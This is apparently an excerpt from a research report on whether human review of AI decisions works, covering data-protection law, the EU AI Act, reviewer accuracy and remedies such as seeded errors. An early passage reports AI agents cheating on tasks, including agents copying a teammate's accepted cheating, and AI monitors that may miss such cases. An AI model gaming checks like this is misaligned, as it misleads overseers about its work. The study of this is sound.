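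Better agents will not settle questions that have no single right answer. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed wanted to use different figures: the average, the highest price or the weekend price. An agent that made no mistakes would still have had to ask or guess which one to use. At ARMMAN, a similar guess could determine which women get calls.

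The other reply is that AI systems can do some of the checking, and there is good evidence that they help. AISI used a language model to read the full record of each run and look for cheating, on a scale that would be impractical by hand. But its researchers had to refine this monitor several times, and they treat its counts as minimums because it may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, also used AI to review agents' records. People confirmed each case of successful cheating that it reported, but the agency warns that the tool may have missed others. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that both human inspection and AI judges can be unreliable. All this work relied on specialists, so it doesn't show that a programme manager could run such a monitor alone.

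Catching one agent's fault may not protect the rest of a team. In Vaid's experiments, when agents saw a teammate's cheating accepted, 94% of them cheated too, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected it.

As at Penda, a second check adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. Suppose an AI checker catches 80 of 100 wrong results and a manager then reviews the other 20. If the manager catches about 54% of them, the rate at which participants in the third study caught errors, about nine wrong results remain. But the checker may have missed those 20 because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is also why many of Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants accepted wrong answers. In that case, the manager could miss most of them too.

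## What do laws require of the human reviewer?

A manager who approves an AI agent's work without finding its mistakes may still change which legal rules apply to it. Some laws restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, so they no longer apply once a person plays a meaningful part. Other laws require human oversight if the system is high-risk.

### Decisions by machine alone

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, takes the first approach. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention,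 express their view and contest the decision.

The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching this article and a related duty to inform people, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some with persistently low ratings. In Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026), the authority's deputy chair says a human should have reviewed these decisions first. Uber has appealed.

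A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee sign off on whatever the software produces. The Court of Justice of the European Union made this harder in a December 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving SCHUFA's score, which predicted whether the person would repay. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant could have been left without an explanation, because SCHUFA would not have counted as making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

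Whether Article 22 applies can therefore depend on how much people rely on a score, which is difficult to measure. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) cites an audit of VioGén, Spain's system for assessing domestic violence risk, which found that police followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The police may have relied heavily on the system, or they might have reached many of the same conclusions without it, as the Dane County judge did.

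The UK kept Article 22 after leaving the EU but has since replaced it with looser rules, set out in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR chapter *Rights of the data subject*. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Most others are allowed, but since 5 February 2026 Article 22C has required organisations to tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22D lets ministers specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement.

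These four safeguards don't apply if an official was meaningfully involved, so a claimant can have fewer rights under Article 22C after a poor human review than after no review. The person may have other protections. UK benefit claimants, for example, can ask for a decision to be reconsidered and then appeal to a tribunal.

### What counts as meaningful

The ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) gives draft guidance on what counts as human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while it can still be changed, consider the data behind it and have the authority to alter it. They also need enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. They should review every decision, because occasional spot checks leave some people's cases unreviewed. Designing the system or entering the data doesn't count as review.

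SAHELI would fail this test because nobody reviewed the names on its weekly list. If ARMMAN operated in the UK and the calls counted as significant, it would need to provide the safeguards in Article 22C.

Farah, the invented reviewer whose overrides lowered accuracy, could meet the ICO's criteria. She checks every claim, has the power to override and may have had plenty of training. The ICO wants organisations to record how the person was involved, but its criteria do not include whether that involvement improved the decisions.

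Many organisations may not realise that their reviewers fall short of what the law requires. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* reports that the ICO spoke with 30 employers about automated recruitment and concluded that many were probably making solely automated decisions. Consultation on the ICO's draft guidance on automated decisions closed in May 2026, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the guidance as forthcoming in mid-November.

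In the DWP's test of AI to select Universal Credit claims for review, it is unclear whether selecting a claim counts as a "significant" decision. The draft guidance defines a decision broadly enough to cover the selection, but being selected may not affect a claimant seriously enough to be significant. If it does, an official who later checks the claim carefully and clears it cannot make the selection lawful, because human involvement has to come before the organisation applies a decision to someone.

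### A duty to ask whether the tool works

An official who does make the final decision may also have a duty under English common law to ask the right question and take reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. Lord Diplock set out this test in a 1976 House of Lords case about Tameside council, near Manchester, which had abandoned a plan to replace its grammar schools. The education secretary ordered the council to carry out the plan. He doubted that it could select pupils for the grammar schools in time, since teachers were threatening not to cooperate. But he had not found out whether the council could manage without them, and the House of Lords ruled against him.

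Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that the duty of reasonable inquiry covers AI recommendations. If AI materially influences a decision, the inquiry should cover whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as the facts of the case. For example, a benefits office that relies heavily on an AI to refuse claims might need to know how often those refusals are wrong. How much the office must find out would depend on the statute and on how heavily officials rely on the tool.

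The duty to investigate is limited because the authority decides what to investigate, and a court intervenes only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that this standard is demanding enough for AI and suggests closer scrutiny where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate because, once officials depend on an AI system, information about its reliability becomes central to a rational decision.

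No statute says this explicitly, but a ruling under equality law makes it more plausible. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached its equality duty by never checking whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. An officer looked at each match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not accept this as a substitute for investigating the software. The same reasoning would help a claimant if the caseworker had read the file carefully but the agency had never tested the AI.

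### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act takes the second approach and requires oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. It divides the work between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The table summarises Article 14 (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*; European Commission, *Article 14*) and gives examples of what each clause might mean for a benefits office.

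| Clause | What it requires | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 14(1) | People can effectively oversee the system while it is in use, with the help of a suitable interface | The screen shows which records led to a refusal |
| 14(2) | Oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Reviewers look for wrongful refusals as well as overpayments |
| 14(3) | Measures fit the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. The provider builds them in or specifies them for the deployer | The provider adds an override button and tells the office which claims need an expert |
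| 14(4)(a)–(c) | Overseers can understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias and interpret its output | Training includes cases that the AI got wrong |
| 14(4)(d)–(e) | Overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output, and can stop the system | A caseworker can approve a claim that the AI would refuse |
| 14(5) | Two competent people separately confirm a remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and borders | None, unless the office identifies people this way |

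Most of these clauses concern what overseers are able to do, but overseers may never use an override even if it works well. The clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it, and awareness may not help much. Gaudeul and colleagues warned professionals about a biased AI, and the warning had no measurable effect.

Article 26, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them. This addresses a failure that Article 14 could miss, since improving software does not give the people using it real authority. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could override it, but the EDPS reports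 that they had too much work and too little training, and that some managers discouraged or even prohibited overrides.

An annex lists the high-risk uses, which include deciding who can get essential public benefits and services, scoring people's creditworthiness, prioritising emergency calls, selecting job applicants, and some uses in education, policing, migration and the courts. The annex doesn't name child-welfare screening, so whether a tool like Allegheny's counts as high-risk would depend on how its use fits the listed categories. The annex doesn't list planning ranger patrols to find snares either.

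These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them a few weeks before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the annex and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products covered by EU safety law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision as the reasons. It also softens a general duty on AI literacy. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now have to take measures to help staff learn about it.

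### Canada and the United States

Canada also ties oversight to risk. Under the 2021 version of its rules, federal agencies using high-risk systems had to include human intervention and have a person make the final decision (Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). This goes further than Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people be able to intervene but doesn't generally require them to make each decision.

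In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum requiring federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI before use, train its operators, provide suitable human oversight and offer people a way to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer could waive requirements in particular cases. The memorandum set no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

### Do these rules make bad tools acceptable?

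Green surveyed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms, including 23 laws or proposed laws, and thinks most of them wrongly assume that people can oversee algorithms. Most research suggests that people cannot do this reliably. The experiments described earlier broadly support Green's view, although Allegheny's screeners limited the damage from wrong scores.

Green also argues that if a flawed algorithm becomes acceptable once a person reviews its output, an agency has less reason to ask whether it should use the algorithm at all. The review gives everyone a false sense of security, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

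The EDPS describes the same danger using Madeleine Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can take the blame for a failure and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. The driver was partly to blame, but Uber had designed a job that required someone to stay alert while the car did nearly all the driving. Investigators also faulted Uber for failing to guard against such inattention. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and prosecutors did not charge Uber.

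Contracts can shift responsibility too. The UK Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) concludes that technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and are less able to spot the risks. A benefits office that takes on this liability may in turn blame a caseworker who had 15 seconds to check a claim. The AI Act gives individual overseers some protection, because Articles 14 and 26 place their duties on providers and deployers instead.

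Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision, with evidence that it improves human decisions and that the planned oversight works. The agency would then publish this justification and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification. Agencies could not use an algorithm that is untrustworthy or violates fundamental rights, even with a human reviewer.

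This rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it would have to allow supervised trials, because an agency cannot learn how its own caseworkers will use a tool until some of them use it. Proof is also expensive. Detecting a modest gain in accuracy takes a large trial, and a small agency might abandon a useful tool because it could not afford one. Regulators could reduce the cost by letting agencies with similar staff and cases share evidence.

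### Review for the sake of dignity

Some defenders of human review would reject accuracy as the main test. Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want a person to hear their explanation and take responsibility for the answer, even if the answer stays the same. Unlike an algorithm, which applies the rule it has, a person can also recognise that a rule doesn't fit an unusual case. Green accepts much of this, citing the argument that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics and context. Green also cites research finding that people see algorithmic decisions as less fair and feel dehumanised when an algorithm evaluates them.

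This is a strong argument for a reviewer who listens, but it hardly applies to one who silently approves recommendations, because the claimant never gets to speak and may not know the reviewer exists. The benefit also has to be weighed against the reviewer's mistakes. Farah's review leaves 30 more people per 1,000 with a wrong decision than the AI alone would, and wrongly refusing someone support also harms their dignity.

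Human review on request would keep much of the benefit with fewer needless overrides, because the reviewer would see only contested cases. But it helps only people who know they can complain, and it does little for them if the reviewer cannot consider new evidence, as applicants for South Africa's relief grant found. It also can't replace earlier checks when the first decision does harm that an appeal cannot undo, such as an unnecessary investigation of a family.

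### Does any rule require proof?

Besides the presence of a reviewer, the EDPS paper calls for regular external audits of how far staff depend on the system, whether they have time to disagree with it, and whether their training and workplace culture encourage them to do so. Where staff rely heavily on the system's recommendations, it says organisations should presume that the process is automated and oversee it accordingly. Like Green, it also recommends public evaluation and approval before deployment, and it calls for standard measures of how well reviewers detect and correct errors. However, the paper does not interpret the law or create obligations.

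None of the rules described here expressly requires an organisation to measure whether its reviewers improve decisions. Under the GDPR and its UK counterpart, the question is whether a person was involved. Even on Huq's reading, the *Tameside* duty would require reasonable inquiries about the tool but not a test of the reviewer.

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of whether people can oversee a system effectively. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers to test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds chosen in advance, and to ensure that the systems meet the Act's requirements, including Article 14 on human oversight. One could read this as a duty to test the oversight too, but the Act doesn't specify which errors overseers should catch, or how many. A provider's test with its own volunteers might also reveal little about oversight in a busy benefits office.

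The technical standards could settle how to test oversight, and the postponement gives their drafters more time. If the standards require only the kind of checklist that Langer and colleagues describe, an office that employs Farah could comply without learning that her review does more harm than good. Requiring the office to measure her hit rate and false-alarm rate would reveal the problem.

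## Which changes make human oversight work better?

Even after measuring Farah's review, the benefits office would still have to work out what to change. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to look for the cause. They argue that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power:** The person can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that does nothing is only a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that managers ignore by default.
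- **Epistemic access:** The person knows enough to see a risk and to choose an action that would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** The person can decide on an action and carry it out, which takes rest and attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** The person wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone the system affects.

Fixing one condition achieves little if another is missing. ARMMAN's health workers knew things about the women that the AI didn't, but they couldn't edit the list. Farah can override the AI, but doesn't know how rarely it is wrong.

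Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions also make someone morally responsible for the outcome. Participants in a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026) seem to have felt this. Those who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between their actions and the drone's crash.

The four conditions come from philosophical argument, and Sterz and colleagues do not settle how much of each is enough. The conditions are most useful for choosing a remedy that fits the problem.

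| Remedy | Condition it mainly serves | Who has tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding before seeing the AI's answer | Epistemic access | Mostly members of the public |
| Evidence the reviewer can check | Epistemic access | Law students |
| Training and feedback | All four | Clinical officers, members of the public |
| Seeded errors in routine work | Self-control, epistemic access | Students in a laboratory, airport screeners |
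| Breaks and rotation | Self-control | Airport screeners and mammogram readers, none of them reviewing AI |
| Enough time per case | Epistemic access, self-control | The same two professions |
| Authority to stop the system | Causal power | No trial, but failures where staff lacked it |
| Separate roles and better incentives | Fitting intentions | Proposed only |

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

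A risk score can anchor reviewers, drawing their attention to facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues suggest that reviewers may judge the score better if they reach their own decision before seeing it. Mitchell and colleagues add that recording this first decision gives auditors something to check.

The measured benefit is small. Green and Chen's participants did only slightly better when they made their own estimate first.

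One reason may be that people who decide first tend to stick with their answer whether or not it is right. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes a small exploratory analysis of 27 people who answered questions and then saw the AI's answers. When the two differed, people switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time if they had been least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they had been most confident. Sticking with confident answers helps only if confident people are usually right, and in Green and Chen's first experiment confident people tended to do worse.

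Experts can be just as bad at telling when an AI is right. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and saw an AI's ratings, some with planted errors. They revised 17% of their own ratings where the AI was right and 21% where it was wrong.

Deciding first also takes time, and people like such systems less. A benefits office might reasonably require it only for difficult claims.

### Explanations and evidence

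*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies for over-reliance on AI into two kinds. One gets people to weigh the evidence themselves, and the other helps them understand the AI and how certain its outputs are.

Explanations of the AI's reasoning have often failed to improve oversight. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which studied tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning from the AI made people more likely to make mistakes when its suggestion was wrong. Highlighting parts of the text had no notable effect. Sterz and colleagues report that displaying the AI's confidence has produced inconsistent results.

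Giving reviewers evidence they can check looks more promising. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, using debt cases from the Superior Court of Los Angeles County. A default judgment is a ruling for the party that sued when the other side doesn't respond. Court attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, checking more than a dozen legal requirements. In 188 cases where the court had granted judgment, the researchers found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% needed corrections before judgment was granted.

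Their assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, searches each case for evidence on seven requirements. It extracts quotations, and software confirms that they appear in the file. The assistant then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links each quotation to the highlighted page.

The researchers randomly assigned 66 law students to work with or without the assistant, after 80 minutes of training. The comparison covers 204 case reviews in each group. With the assistant, average accuracy per requirement rose from about 88% to 94%, and review time fell by 26%.

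In the table, precision is the share of the students' rejections that were correct, and recall is the share of real defects they found.

| Requirement | Fewer errors | Time saved | Precision without and with AI | Recall without and with AI | Real defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 47% | 34% | 0.41, 0.57 | 0.91, 0.97 | 32 |
| Debtor's address | 48% | 31% | 0.34, 0.57 | 0.68, 0.63 | 19 |
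| Request consistent with the original complaint | 5% | 24% | 0.46, 0.49 | 0.61, 0.94 | 18 |
| Balance owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 62% | 30% | 0.30, 0.57 | 0.79, 0.86 | 14 |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 44% | 18% | 0.12, 0.21 | 0.50, 0.50 | 6 |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 60% | 7% | – | – | 0 |
| Sworn declaration | 57% | 30% | – | – | 0 |

The error reductions were statistically significant for the payment date, the address and the balance. The time savings were significant for everything except the record of ownership and the proof of agreement.

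Students rejected fewer valid cases, and their recall fell only for the address, by one case. It rose most for consistency with the complaint, where they found 17 of the 18 defects instead of 11. With so few defects, the study could easily have missed a modest loss of recall.

Students with the assistant also did slightly better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. These differences were not shown to be significant, but they contrast with the average result in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis. Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but still followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right.

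Much of the success probably comes from how easy the answers are to check. A reviewer can check a highlighted payment date in seconds, whereas finding it in about 55 pages is slow. Checking a benefit claim against payslips is similar, but a reviewer can't look up in ARMMAN's records what a call to Chitra would change.

The study had no group that saw recommendations without citations, so it can't show how much the citations helped. When a student ran out of time, the software marked the remaining requirements as satisfied, which may have lowered the accuracy of the slower, unaided students. Court staff have more experience than the students but less time, and they could become careless after months of use. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court.

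### Training, feedback and seeded errors

The best evidence here on training professionals comes from Penda's coaching, which taught clinical officers to act on the AI's advice but not to tell good advice from bad. Sterz and colleagues recommend practice with the system's actual errors, which can help people recognise such errors later. For Farah, the most useful feedback might be a monthly count of how many of her overrides were right.

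Errors can be hard to spot even for experts. Experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. By the break-even formula, overriding the AI whenever they disagreed would raise accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 19% of the time, even if every override of an error produced the right rating.

Seeded errors can improve attention as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students searched for a letter T among Ls. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T. Adding displays with a known T, followed by feedback, helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with hardly any false alarms.

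When the students had to look for both T and O, the benefit depended on how often each letter appeared in the added displays. Seeds therefore need to resemble the errors that matter. If a benefits office seeds only impossible dates of birth, its reviewers may get better at spotting those errors but few others. A further experiment suggested that the seeds worked by making targets seem more common, and not through feedback alone.

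Airports have made seeding routine. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that it also gives screeners regular feedback, which real threats are too rare to provide. In AI oversight, seeding is mostly a proposal. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) suggests that AI companies measure the share of seeded flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues propose giving reviewers who miss a seeded item a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could reuse the data to rate staff.

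### Breaks, rotation and time

Studies of professionals suggest that pace matters more than regular breaks in preventing approval fatigue. European rules limit airport screeners to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray work. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023), 22 screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time over four months, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. The longer sessions reduced the hit rate, the share of projected threats that screeners caught, only when the workload was high, because screeners then sped up. In an earlier airport study that the paper cites, the hit rate of screeners who handled more than 5.4 images a minute fell from 94% to 87% after half an hour.

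Specialists who read mammograms did not lose accuracy over long sessions. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) analysed the work of 360 specialists on more than a million women. As they read 200 women's mammograms without a 20-minute break, the share of cancers they detected did not change. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, mainly because there were fewer false alarms. These specialists chose their own pace and breaks.

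Neither group was checking an AI's answers, and reading a benefit claim differs from searching an image. Still, a manager with a limited budget should probably reduce the number of cases per hour before imposing a rotation. Rotation may also preserve skills by having staff work without AI for part of the week, but that remains a proposal.

### Authority and motives

The case for giving staff authority to stop a system rests mainly on failures such as Robodebt, where officers who saw that the debts were wrong could not change the method. Buser and colleagues' study had a stopping rule, as the aviation authorities allowed it only if the researchers monitored detection and would stop at once if security were at risk. Yorke notes that the EU's AI Act also requires organisations to suspend a high-risk system under certain conditions.

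The authority to override an AI is of little use if reviewers have reasons not to use it. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager whose duties to prevent unfairness and to invite only the best candidates may seem to conflict. They also warn that reviewers may avoid overriding the AI if each override requires a report. An office could reduce this deterrent by also asking reviewers to give reasons for a random sample of the outputs they accept. Mitchell and colleagues propose that people who benefit from approving an AI's output should not oversee it, and that employers should drop targets that reward speed over scrutiny.

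### Sending people only some of the cases

Selective routing gives people more time per case by showing them only some cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a version in which the AI produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system uses the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. On some tasks, restricting people's choices like this has made decisions more accurate.

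Other systems use the AI's confidence score to decide which cases a person reviews, but this method can fail badly. In Yorke's experiment with questions to the prime minister, the rule flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 for human review. With the standard set-up, it flagged 36% of answers. Of the answers it didn't flag, 83.6% were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers. These figures imply that about two-thirds of the errors would have reached a reviewer.

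When GPT-4o reasoned before answering, the same rule flagged only 0.9% of answers, so fewer than 3% of the errors could have reached a reviewer. The software may have read the score before the model settled on its answer. The experiment shows which errors reviewers would have had a chance to correct, but Yorke didn't observe any reviewers, so we don't know how many they would have corrected.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) uses a simulation to compare three ways of choosing what staff should double-check before a state pays food benefits: a risk score for each case, AI flags on specific details, or both. The benefits come from the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income US households buy food. From October 2027, states will have to pay part of the benefits if overpayments and underpayments reach 6% of the total.

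Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above 6%, 25 fell below that level with the risk score alone, 19 with AI flags alone and 26 with the two combined. Where the risk score alone and the combination both succeeded, the risk score alone typically took about seven times as much review time as the combination.

Much of this advantage comes from assumptions about the reviewers. Chohlas-Wood assumed that a reviewer takes 10 minutes to check one part of a case, such as earned income, and has a 50% chance of correcting any errors there. In the simulation, checking an AI flag takes 5 minutes, 80% of flags point to real errors, and the reviewer corrects 80% of those. With flags, a correction therefore takes an average of 5/(0.8 × 0.8), or about 8 minutes. Without them, it takes 10/(0.2 × 0.5) = 100 minutes if one part in five contains an error.

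The combination stayed cheaper than the risk score in most jurisdictions when Chohlas-Wood varied these assumptions. But in the simulation, a false flag only wastes time and never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment to a wrong one. Real reviewers may be less reliable, since the health workers in Kano followed good and bad AI suggestions at nearly the same rate.

AI flags also miss errors that leave no trace in the documents, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Any office that uses selective routing should therefore have people check a random sample of the cases it would otherwise skip. It should also track delays and wrongful refusals, which the simulation did not measure.

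### Oversight by other people

Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends on how the professionals who use an AI relate to one another, to its developers and to the people it affects. A caseworker who gets a convincing answer from an AI may stop asking colleagues for advice. Banks cites a study in which leading language models endorsed users' judgements 49% more often than people did.

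Banks reports no test of this theory, but it fits some of the cases described earlier. Allegheny's screeners limited the harm from wrong scores, yet the fault that caused them lasted more than a year. At ARMMAN, staff told the researchers about wrong numbers, and the researchers changed the rules for everyone.

Appeals bring in the person who knows the facts best. Under the AI Act, people can also complain to a regulator and, for some decisions, get an explanation. But many people never object. Worledge and colleagues note that defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases at the Los Angeles court. An absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that decisions are accurate, and an agency should re-decide some cases that nobody has appealed.

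Outside auditors can do this, as the researchers did when they found defects in judgments the court had already granted. Auditors could also use a second measure from *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, the time between an AI's action and a person's correction. It is split into the time taken to flag the problem, review it and fix it. In Allegheny, this measure would have shown how slow the repair was. However, Yorke points out that under the AI Act, providers assess their own systems for many high-risk uses, which falls well short of the public approval that Green proposes.

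### What ARMMAN could do

Suppose ARMMAN used an AI to choose 1,000 women a week for calls. Based on the best-supported remedies, reviewers would probably do better with fewer names, enough time, records they can check and realistic seeded errors. All figures in the illustrative budget below are assumptions.

| Task | Assumption | Paid hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| Health workers review names | 60 flagged names, 40 random ones and 5 seeded ones, at 3 minutes each | 5.25 |
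| Prepare seeded records and give feedback | One hour a week | 1 |
| Discuss errors and patterns | Three health workers and a manager for half an hour | 2 |
| Follow up complaints and requests for calls | Two hours a week | 2 |
| Paid panel of mothers | Eight women for two hours each quarter | 1.25 |
| Outside audit | Two days each quarter | 1.25 |
| Total | | 12.75 |

This is about a third of a full-time job, whereas reviewing all 1,000 names at the same speed would take 50 hours. Software could flag names with dead numbers or conflicting records, and health workers could add others. Each name would come with its call history and past notes. A seeded record might describe an invented woman whose notes mention a lost pregnancy, and the software would remove it before anyone made a call. Health workers could still halt distressing calls, and the manager could still suspend the AI.

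Nobody can rank thousands of women unaided, so deciding before seeing the AI's output would not suit this task. A manager who is changing the priorities, however, could usefully write down which groups should gain before opening an AI agent's candidate plans.

If all these hours were taken from calling time and each call took 10 minutes, ARMMAN would make about 76 fewer calls a week. At the rate in the 2021 trial, those calls would have prevented about 30 lost weeks of listening.

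ARMMAN could test whether the review is worth the time it takes. When a reviewer proposed replacing one woman on the list with another for reasons other than safety, the software would make the swap in a random half of cases. ARMMAN would then compare the two women's combined listening in pairs that were swapped and pairs that were not. If the swaps made no difference, it could return most of the review time to calls and keep the checks that prevent distress.
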